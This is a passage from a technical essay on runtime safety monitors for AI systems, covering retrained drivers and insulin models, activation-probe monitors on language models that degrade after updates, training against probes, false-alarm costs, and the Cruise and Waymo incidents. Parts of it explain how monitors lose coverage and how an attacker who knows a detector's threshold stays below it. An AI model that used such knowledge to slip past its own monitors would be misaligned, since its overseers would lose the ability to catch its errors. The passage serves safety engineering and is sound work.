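Popov and Strigini's *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (2010) made this argument for software in general. Many engineers trusted a program paired with a simple checker more than two independently written programs, because a program and its checker do different jobs. Popov and Strigini showed that a program with a checker is just as hard to assess.

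One of their examples is a program that computes the sine of a number between 0 and 2. The checker raises an alarm if the answer is above 1 or clearly above the input, since neither is possible. For an input of 1.5, the right answer is about 0.997. The checker catches a program that returns 1.2 but not one that returns 0.5. If a programmer fixed a bug that produced answers above 1 and introduced one that produced answers far too low, coverage would fall from 100% to zero without any change to the checker.

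The same thing can happen with an insulin model. In a hypothetical case, the model makes 100,000 dose decisions, 10,000 of them during exercise. The monitor cannot detect exercise. It resolves 95% of hazardous doses in ordinary conditions but only 20% during exercise.

| Model | Hazards, ordinary | Hazards, exercise | Coverage | Hazards that get through | Shortcut's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
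| Version 1 | 90 | 10 | 87.5% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Version 2 | 10 | 10 | 57.5% | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Version 3 | 10 | 20 | 45% | 16.5 | 3.75 |

The shortcut reuses the 87.5% coverage measured with version 1. Version 2 is an improvement, but by much less than the shortcut estimates. Version 3 creates 70% fewer hazards than version 1, but more of them reach the patient.

Popov and Strigini express the error as a covariance. Let *q* be the controller's average error probability over all decisions, and *c* the monitor's average coverage over the same decisions. Then:

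probability of an unresolved error = *q*(1 − *c*) − covariance

The covariance measures whether the monitor does better or worse in the situations where the controller errs most. Version 1 errs equally often in both conditions, so the covariance is zero and the shortcut works. For version 3, *q* is 0.0003 and *c* is 0.875, so the first term is 0.0000375. The covariance is −0.0001275, because the errors are concentrated where the monitor is weakest. Subtracting it from the first term gives 0.000165, or 16.5 in 100,000. The covariance can be positive or negative, so an estimate that leaves it out isn't a safe upper limit.

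A change to the controller is sure to help only if it corrects some errors and adds none. Version 2 could meet this condition, but version 3 doesn't because it makes new errors during exercise. Developers rarely have any assurance that retraining a neural network has added no errors.

Popov and Strigini accept that some coverage figures still hold outside the test. Engineers can test a computer's protection against cosmic rays with a more intense beam of the same mix of radiation. The same kinds of faults occur, only more often, so the measured coverage should hold unless a second fault arrives before the computer has recovered from the first. Deliberately inserted programming errors are less informative, because nobody knows whether they resemble the real ones. The same doubt applies to a monitor tested on artificially corrupted images if the retrained network fails mostly on clear ones.

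### A safer driver in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the driving simulator CARLA. Their primary controller was a single neural network that turned sensor data into driving commands, saved at five stages of training. The monitor contained no AI. It compared successive scans from a lidar, a laser scanner that the network did not use, to locate obstacles and estimate their relative speed. If the car came too close to an obstacle to stop comfortably, the monitor triggered emergency braking.

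The team combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random variations of each to make 2,400 scenarios. Each version of the driver drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the recorded runs with the monitor on. They logged every alarm but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard, and the replay would not have tested the monitor on that crash.

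The table gives the results with twice the normal number of vehicles.

| Stage of training | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.1725 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the second version of the driver crashed 0.69 times per km. The monitor did not prevent a quarter of those crashes, so the monitored car crashed 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.1725 times per km. The fifth version crashed 0.51 times per km on its own, but the monitor did not prevent 40% of those crashes, which left 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.204 per km. The extra training reduced the driver's own crash rate by 26% but increased the monitored car's by 18%. A developer who reused the earlier coverage of 0.75 would have expected the fifth version to crash 0.1275 times per km with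 the monitor.

Between the second and fifth versions, crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from about 0.52 to 0.31 per km, while those it couldn't prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20. Coverage apparently fell because the network had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor handled well.

With the monitor on, the fifth version did worse than the second at all four traffic levels, though by only 4% in the lightest traffic. Averaged over the four levels, the crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. Assuming unchanged coverage would have given 0.107, 39% below the true rate. The fifth version was still safer than the first, third and fourth, so more training did not always make the monitored car worse.

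The paper gives no confidence intervals. Each version had at most 600 crashes at each traffic level, so by a rough calculation chance alone could explain the 18% rise. The fall in coverage from 0.75 to 0.60 is probably too large to be due to chance.

Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. They used one training history, so other training runs might show smaller or larger changes. Their drivers were immature and crashed every few kilometres at best, far more often than any car fit for the road. The replay rules also meant that the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one. In real traffic, sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a driver that learned bolder manoeuvres might trigger such braking more often.

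### Monitors that read the model's internal signals

The lidar monitor worked the same way throughout the experiment, and only the hazards changed. Retraining can affect OMS monitors more directly, because it changes the internal signals they read.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether monitors still work after updates to two language models. The monitors were small classifiers that used the models' internal signals to flag harmful requests, personal information and two other kinds of content. Duan trained them on the original models, froze them, and tested them again after twelve kinds of update, making 2,520 comparisons. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, did little harm, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, lowered it that much in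 43% to 54% of cases.

Monitors for personal information were affected most, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the most stable type. The information was usually still present in the changed signals, but in a different form. In a separate repair test, correcting for that change fixed all 111 monitors that needed it, without newly labelled examples.

A monitor can also fail because its alarm threshold no longer fits, even if it ranks inputs as well as before. If retraining raised every score by 0.2, the AUROC would stay the same, but many more harmless inputs would set off alarms. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) discusses another team's method for resetting the threshold using harmless inputs. The method restores the old false-alarm rate only if those inputs come from the population on which developers validated the threshold.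 The team that created the method recommends checking the monitor at its working threshold after every update.

Duan used the same test prompts before and after each update, so these losses are separate from the effect that Terrosi and colleagues found. A retrained model could make different mistakes and also produce signals that its monitor misreads.

### Controllers trained with protection switched on

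The hazard rate, the other number in the shortcut, can also depend on the protection. Developers often train controllers with reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Leaving a filter or backup controller on during training prevents damage, but the controller being trained may come to rely on it, as some of Phan and colleagues' pole-balancing controllers did.

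Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to find out when a controller comes to depend on its backup. On a simulated two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, controllers trained with a backup docked in 92% of tests with the backup on and 34% with it off. Adding a small penalty for each intervention during training changed these figures to 73% and 46%. On a three-dimensional version, controllers trained with the penalty succeeded in about 90% of tests whether the backup was on or off. Dependence also varied with the random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training, so a developer who repeats a successful training setup may get a dependent controller the next time.

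In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found a similar pattern with a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. Their filter kept the drone within limits on position, speed and tilt. The highest possible return was 250.

| Filter during training | Penalty for each correction | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | 200.2 | 222.1 |
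| On | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| On | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| On | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| On | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a light penalty, the controllers trained with the filter did well while the filter was on but failed almost completely when it was off. A heavier penalty prevented that drop in performance, but those controllers still broke the safety limits when the filter was off. The controllers trained without the filter did worse when it was on, because its corrections disrupted the flying they had learned.

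Developers still have good reasons to train with the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not limit what a controller can eventually achieve. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and operation as critical, because the controller learns to avoid needless corrections. But the developer then has to keep the filter unchanged too. If a manufacturer trained an insulin model behind a dose limiter and later loosened the limiter, a hazard rate measured before the change would no longer apply.

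Some evidence suggests that protection can carry over to a new controller. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter together with one controller, froze the filter, and trained a new controller with it in place. On two simulated tasks, 99.98% and 100% of the new controllers' runs were safe, compared with 100% for the original pairs. Two conditions favoured this result: the filter had learned from random commands as well as recorded ones, and the new controllers had practised with it. In other runs, where the controllers learned without experiencing the filter's corrections, safety fell to 97.5% and 98.4%.

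Developers may also train the controller on a monitor's alarms. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether this would reduce coverage further, since the controller would learn to avoid the mistakes that the monitor detects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that monitoring ideally use different techniques from training, because the main purpose of monitoring is to catch what training missed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for language models. After a model was trained against a detector of harmful content, a newly fitted detector worked almost as well as one fitted to the original model, although some later layers became harder to monitor in one set-up. This supports fitting a new detector after training, but it doesn't show that the old one still works.

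### What each remedy buys

Separate sensors prevent one bad reading from misleading both the controller and the monitor. They can also greatly reduce the testing needed, if their failures are independent. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work on BMW's system for motorway traffic jams that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, gives a simplified example. A car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops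 to support the same estimate.

That hundredfold saving comes entirely from the assumption of independence, which Werling and colleagues make only for a first analysis. Suppose heavy spray makes two of the sensors fail together in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The true failure rate would be ten times the estimate, but the 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such event. Coverage can also change even when the monitor has separate sensors, as it did for the monitor of Terrosi and colleagues.

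Dependence between failures matters less when the event that triggers it is rare. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a model in which a car's driving policy and safety monitors fail more often after a perception error. In ten experiments with the model, this dependence had little effect on accidents, because perception errors were rare and most accidents involved failures that followed correct perception. The failure rates were assumed, so a developer would have to measure them before relying on this result.

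Building the monitor with different methods makes shared flaws less likely. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that diverse designs give some gain in reliability over a single version. But the gain may be shrinking where one AI model checks another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. A preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent this.

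A conservative bound doesn't require predicting the mix of hazards. In the invented insulin case, the monitor resolves at least 20% of each kind of hazard, so at most 80% can get through. With version 3, at most 24 hazards can therefore reach patients, and the true figure is 16.5. The 80% limit also holds for later versions if coverage of each kind of hazard stays the same and nobody has overlooked a kind. But for version 1 the bound is 80 hazards when the true figure is 12.5, so a system that is safe enough may fail to qualify.

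Control engineers can get a much tighter bound from a part simple enough to be free of faults. Suppose they are 99% sure that a dose limiter has no faults, and the model sets a hazardous dose once in 1,000 decisions. If doubts about the two are unrelated, the probability that a hazardous dose reaches a faulty limiter is 1 in 100,000. Retraining the model doesn't change the limiter, so only the hazard rate needs measuring again. The shortcut therefore works for hazards that the limiter is designed to stop, but not for those left to a perception monitor.

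Retesting the controller and monitor together at every change to the AI, as Terrosi and colleagues recommend, measures the accident rate directly but requires the testing that the shortcut avoids. Each retrained insulin model would need the full 300,000 decisions, or about a month of use by 35 patients. Developers can reuse their scenarios, but they must run the new controller through each one because old recordings contain the old controller's mistakes.

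The joint test matters most when the new model looks better by itself. *Physical AI*, a survey of AI for robots (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), notes that retrained models need validation before release. The fifth driver in the CARLA experiment would have passed a validation that compared only the drivers. In an FDA predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer could commit to testing each new model with its monitor and rejecting the update if the combined accident rate rises.

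Some checks can continue after release. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for evidence that a learned barrier function no longer fits the system's behaviour. An alarm can stop the robot or prompt engineers to retrain the function or the controller. An insulin company could run a simpler check after each update by counting the severe lows that occur without an alarm.

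## What does an intervention cost?

A company can make its monitor more sensitive so that it misses fewer severe blood sugar lows, but the monitor would then also interrupt more people who are in no danger. If the response is automatic, as when a pump stops insulin or a car brakes, a false alarm can itself cause harm.

### Why most alarms about rare hazards are false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor checks an insulin system every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks. That makes about 2.9 false alarms a day. A real hazard occurs once in ten days and the monitor catches 90% of them, which makes 0.09 true alarms a day. The share of alarms that are true is

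0.09 / (0.09 + 2.88) ≈ 3%

The user hears 32 false alarms for every true one. In a laboratory test like the missed-meal test, with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless cases, about 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be true.

Better recall would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught every hazard would raise the share of true alarms only to 3.4%. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 checks to 1 in 3,200.

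Developers can reduce false alarms by having the system alert the user only after two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur only about once in 35 days. But a drifting sensor gives many wrong readings in succession, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the second alarm would also delay warnings of real hazards by five minutes.

### When an intervention is worth its cost

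A 3% chance of harm may still justify an interruption if the harm is serious enough. Let *p* be the probability that harm will follow if nobody intervenes, *C*_false the cost of a needless intervention, and *C*_miss the cost of the harm. Suppose for now that intervening always prevents the harm. The expected costs are then:

- intervening: (1 − *p*) × *C*_false
- doing nothing: *p* × *C*_miss

Intervening is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C*_false is less than *p* × *C*_miss. Solving for *p* gives the rule: intervene when

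*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The table shows the threshold for several ratios and the resulting decision for an alarm with a 3% chance of being true.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Respond to a 3% alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No |
| 10 | 9.1% | No |
| 100 | 1.0% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Yes |

If a harm is judged 1,000 times as bad as a needless intervention, the rule allows up to 1,000 needless interventions to prevent one harm. The insulin monitor raises 32 false alarms for each true one, so its break-even ratio is 32 to 1. People who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether to use the monitor. It is worth keeping on for someone who thinks a severe low is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but not for someone who thinks it is 10 times as bad.

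Without an agreed ratio for how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, a comparison cannot produce a single ranking. In the earlier invented comparison of 1,000 dose decisions, monitor A caught 10 more hazards than monitor B but raised 76 more false alarms, so A is better if one miss is worse than 7.6 false alarms. An assessor can report that break-even figure without choosing a ratio, and can reject any monitor that has both more misses and more false alarms than another.

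Whoever sets the alarm threshold is judging how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if they never choose a ratio explicitly. A developer who sets the threshold at 2% has in effect decided that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. If nobody writes that ratio down, patients and regulators cannot challenge it.

The simple rule also holds only if every response works. If a response prevents the harm only half the time, the benefit of intervening halves, and at a ratio of 1,000 to 1 the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. An unreliable response is therefore a reason to intervene less often, unless engineers can improve it.

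### Alarm fatigue and the option to switch off

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on how many came before it. Someone using an automated insulin system may ignore an alarm, silence it or leave automated mode. Leaving automated mode also stops the automatic dose adjustments.

A monitor with lower recall can catch more hazards than one with higher recall if users leave it on more of the time. If hazards are equally likely at all times, a monitor with 90% recall that its user keeps on 60% of the time catches only about 54% of them, while a monitor with 70% recall that stays on catches about 70%.

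According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. This order proved critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, in which the aircraft pulls up when no collision is imminent, would probably make pilots turn the system off.

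In 1995, researchers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured each recovery by the time still available when it began, where zero means the aircraft would just scrape the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that begins with less time than that is not considered a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

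An aircraft at 400 knots travels about 300 m in 1.5 seconds, so the limit leaves little room for errors in the terrain map or the aircraft's position. Pilots can choose between a normal mode and one with smaller safety buffers for low flying, or switch the system off. The designers accepted less protection in some situations to keep the system in use.

The record of Auto GCAS suggests that the trade-off worked. Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, credits the system with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft within nine years of its introduction on the F-16. The US military has extended it to the F-35, and in 2019 a test pilot flew one at low level through West Virginia to confirm that the system gave no false warnings near the ground. The number of rescues is strong evidence that the system prevents crashes. But it doesn't include crashes that the system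 failed to prevent or needless fly-ups, so it cannot show whether 1.5 seconds is the best limit.

The cost rule can explain why designers worry so much about false alarms even when a crash is vastly worse than an interruption. False alarms can lead users to turn the monitor off and lose its protection. Suppose a false alarm is itself a thousandth as bad as a miss, but one in ten makes a user turn the monitor off for good. If the monitor would have prevented one serious harm for every 50 such users, the lost protection adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of a miss to the harm from each false alarm. The total is then 0.003 of a miss, two-thirds of it from lost protection, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.3%.

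The right balance is different for other machines. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift whose doors must not close on a person. Its designers can tolerate many false alarms because a passenger who finds the lift out of service can usually take the stairs.

### Whether a safe response exists

The lift can also stop with its doors open and remain safe. Many systems have no comparable safe state, and an action that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another.

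| Response | Where it can be safe | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a car | In a parking space or at a clear kerb | Another vehicle may hit it, or it may block an ambulance |
| Suspend insulin | For a limited time when glucose is falling | Glucose may rise too high, and ketoacidosis can follow |
| Cut an aircraft's engine | On the ground, away from traffic | In the air, the aircraft must glide to wherever it can land |

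In safety standards for automated cars, a "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped state. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term overstates the requirement, because the standard that defines it requires only a stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Other available actions may carry less risk.

The response can also fail because of the problem that triggered the alarm. Auto GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls up, which is safe only if its reading of the aircraft's orientation is correct. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. A failure monitor therefore blocks the recovery if that unit has failed, and interlocks block it during landing or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre.

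### Fallback-safe model predictive control

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a way to ensure that a safe response is available before an alarm occurs. MPC stands for model predictive control, which many insulin systems use to choose doses. In this paper, it plans the movements of a machine that locates itself with a camera and a neural network.

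The design assumes that some simpler sensors remain accurate when the network fails. A delivery drone, for example, may lose track of its position but still measure its speed and tilt. Engineers use these trusted measurements to define a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can stay safe indefinitely without the network. The drone's recovery set might contain every state in which it has landed in a field with its motors off, because it no longer needs to detect obstacles there.

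The controller repeats these steps:

1. It computes a normal plan towards the goal, using the network's estimate of the drone's position.
2. It computes a fallback plan that uses only the trusted sensors. This plan must stay safe and reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, even with the worst expected wind and the largest tolerated error in the starting position.
3. It gives both plans the same first command and executes that command.
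4. If the monitor then detects that the network has failed, the drone follows the rest of the stored fallback plan. Otherwise the controller plans again.

Because the two plans share their first command, the controller may take a step towards its goal only if a safe retreat remains possible afterwards. Black-Box Simplex also stores a safe plan in case the next one fails, but Sinha and colleagues require the stored plan to work without the perception system. They also let the machine rely on its network in normal conditions, within a stated error bound, so that it can do tasks that would otherwise be impossible.

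Engineers also have to choose that error bound. A smaller bound restricts normal operation less but makes the system declare a sensor failure more often. Suppose an insulin system reads 180 mg/dL, each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, and a fixed background rate would otherwise hold it steady. The algorithm wants to give 2 units. If the sensor could be wrong by 20, the true value might be 160, and the system could give up to 2.25 units without letting glucose fall below 70, even if it got no further readings. If engineers allow for an error of 40, the limit falls to 1.75 units, and the patient gets less insulin than the algorithm wanted.

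The monitor needs an alarm threshold too. Sinha and colleagues set it with a form of conformal prediction. They run the system in varied conditions, record the monitor's anomaly score at the first perception failure in each run, and use those scores to judge new ones. Using only the first failure avoids the problem that successive camera images resemble one another. If the calibration runs contain *m* failures, the probability of missing a failure is at most

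δ + 1/(*m* + 1)

where δ is a risk level that the engineers choose. A limit of 5% therefore needs more than 19 recorded failures. The result holds however poor the anomaly score is, although a poor score causes more false alarms. It also requires that the conditions in use match those in the calibration runs, and it weakens as they diverge.

Two drone simulations tested the planning, using a monitor that always detected failures at once. In one, the drone lost its vision while landing. The fallback-safe controller broke off the landing and flew up into open space, while a controller without a fallback plan crashed. In the other, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. The fallback-safe controller slowed down near the road so it could still land on the near side, and crossed only once it had found a plan that could reach the far side. A controller that looked for a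 fallback only after its vision failed came down on the road.

A third simulation tested the whole system with an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The team had trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the team tested the monitor on 900 new runs. The share of missed failures stayed within the guaranteed limit at every risk level, and false alarms were close to zero even at a limit of 5%. At a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

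More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped in that last test would otherwise have failed. The rest, less than a fifth, would have stayed within the limits anyway. Most of these needless stops presumably do not count as false alarms in the paper, because the network's error had exceeded its bound. They are another case in which a model error would have caused no harm.

The results support planning a retreat in advance, but only for the hazards in the simulation. The safety rule required the aircraft to stay within 6 m of the centre line and did not cover other traffic, although an aircraft stopped on an active runway can obstruct one that is landing. The method also has no rule for returning to normal operation after a fallback, so a person would have to clear the fault. That may be acceptable for one aircraft, but a fleet of stopped vehicles needs many people at once.

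### Cruise: a pullover that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over. It stopped with her underneath, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, explains the second movement. After a collision, the software either kept the vehicle still or pulled it out of traffic, depending on the type of impact. It misclassified this one as a side impact and began pulling over. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 vehicles and stated that the taxi would have stayed where it was with the new version.

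Koopman reconstructed the timing from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to move again about a twentieth of a second later. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. The taxi reached 7.7 mph and stopped only after its software detected a slipping wheel. Without that detection, it might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet.

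Pulling over, the intended safe response, depended on knowing what was around and under the car, which staying still would not have required. The perception system had just lost track of the pedestrian. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. In Sinha and colleagues' terms, Cruise's fallback relied on a measurement that the car could no longer trust.

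The cost rule supports the same conclusion. The software had braked because it detected something in its path that might be a person. If trapping and dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay still whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.1%. After a collision with a possible pedestrian, the chance is surely higher than that.

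Koopman suggests a possible reason for the designers' choice. Cruise had faced intense criticism for stranded cars that blocked streets, which gave it a motive to clear the road quickly. The investigation reports do not establish that this was the reason. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, whatever the public pressure to keep traffic moving.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a test fleet would have to drive at least 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out even the higher rate. Engineers were more likely to find the fault by examining the assumptions behind the pullover manoeuvre than by test driving.

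### Waymo: cars that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes wait for a person to confirm remotely that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some stood in the road while they waited.

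Waymo confirmed to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, that a car waits until remote staff have dealt with its request. In the same filing, the company said that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported that Waymo's data also showed 1,593 stoppages, so some cars must have stopped more than once. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stoppages as vehicles.

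According to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. At an earlier conference with the state regulator, a Waymo representative had acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

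Each car's request was reasonable by itself, but the system failed because the requests came together. If 829 cars each needed help 1% of the time, independently of one another, about eight would need it at any moment, and more than 20 would hardly ever need it at once. In a power cut, the requests are no longer independent, because every car in the area meets dark traffic signals at the same time.

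When requests arrive faster than remote assistants can answer them, the queue grows quickly. Suppose ten assistants each answer one request a minute. Nine requests a minute cause short delays, but at twelve the queue grows by two cars every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait 12 minutes. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported, but the company declined to tell the hearing the ratio of assistants to cars.

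Stopped cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that this happened with some of the robotaxis, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is hard to do if each remote assistant handles one car in isolation. Dependence on remote staff is also a security risk, because an attacker who could trigger many requests for help might be able to stop a fleet.

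Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Tests of a single car would have found little wrong with its response. A developer has to test the fleet, the remote staff and the emergency telephone line together, when all of them are busiest.

At the hearing, a company manager said Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark signals need not contact remote staff (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check. The effect on safety depends on how often remote staff used to tell cars not to go, which Waymo did not include in its account of the outage.

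The company can also withdraw cars before they stall. When heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, Waymo had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, and paused the service at about 11 am. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Pausing early limits how many cars can get stuck, but leaves passengers without a service they may want most in bad weather.

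### More stops or more risk

Cruise's car moved when it should have waited, and many of Waymo's cars made the opposite error. People who study these incidents disagree about which error a designer should prefer.

Stopping more often can make sense because a stationary car usually does less damage than a moving one that has misread its surroundings. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests for this reason, when its fleet was smaller. At the San Francisco hearing, a Waymo representative said its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse in the city than human drivers do. If caution contributes much to that figure, occasional traffic jams may be acceptable.

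City officials object that the burden falls on other people. The head of San Francisco's emergency department complained that first responders had become roadside assistance for Waymo, which risked delaying help to people in life-threatening danger. Crash rates do not measure such delays, even if a patient waits 40 minutes longer for an ambulance. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire, when clear roads matter most.

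The designers of Auto GCAS would also object to frequent stops because people abandon protection that gets in their way. But their solution does not transfer easily to a robotaxi. A pilot who switches off an annoying system can still fly the plane, whereas a driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so withholding an intervention may leave no protection at all. Gao and colleagues describe the same tension in robots generally, where fewer human interventions can reduce costs but withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe.

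Better remote assistance would ease the conflict. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. Koopman told Reuters he wants companies to prove that they can handle an earthquake (*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, carried by Cyprus Mail, 2026). Both proposals would make waiting less disruptive, so designers could keep the caution that Cruise's car lacked without filling the streets with stopped cars. They would also require paying staff who have little to do on most days.

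Designers can also let the threshold vary with the situation. If one stopped car costs 1 unit and a dangerous crossing costs 1,000, a car should stop when the risk exceeds 0.1%. If a hundred cars have already stopped nearby and another might close the last route for ambulances, one more stop might cost 50 units, which raises the threshold to 4.8%. This calculation depends on where the other cars are and what emergency services need, so a single car cannot make it, and the operator has to make it for the fleet with information from the city.

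Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, would require such arrangements before giving a system more freedom. They want each safety property to have a measurable signal, a preset action and a named person or team responsible for escalation. For a robotaxi fleet, the signal could be how long cars wait for remote staff, and the action could be to stop accepting passengers once the wait exceeds a few minutes.

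To set that limit well, operators would have to record how long each stop lasted, whom it delayed and whether it prevented a collision. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

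## Does protection against accidents also protect against attacks?

A monitor that performs better against accidental faults can perform worse against attacks. Suppose that of every 1,000 accidental faults in a glucose sensor, 990 are sudden jumps and 10 are slow drifts. Monitor A catches every jump but no drifts, so it catches 99% of the faults. Monitor B catches 90% of each kind. Monitor A is better against accidents, but an attacker who knows its weakness would cause only slow drifts. Monitor A would miss all of them, so Monitor B would be better against that attacker.

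Monitor B's 90% may not hold under attack either, because an attacker who knows the alarm threshold can try to stay below it. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who knows the detector completely and adapts to every change in its threshold. By definition, every detector has a detection rate of zero against this attacker, so that rate can't be used to rank detectors.

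### Measuring the damage from undetected attacks

Urbina and colleagues study detectors that predict each sensor reading from a physical model and raise an alarm when the actual reading is too far from the prediction. To stay hidden, an attacker has to keep the false readings physically plausible, which limits the damage. They therefore propose comparing detectors on a graph with two axes:

- the greatest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause
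- the expected time between false alarms

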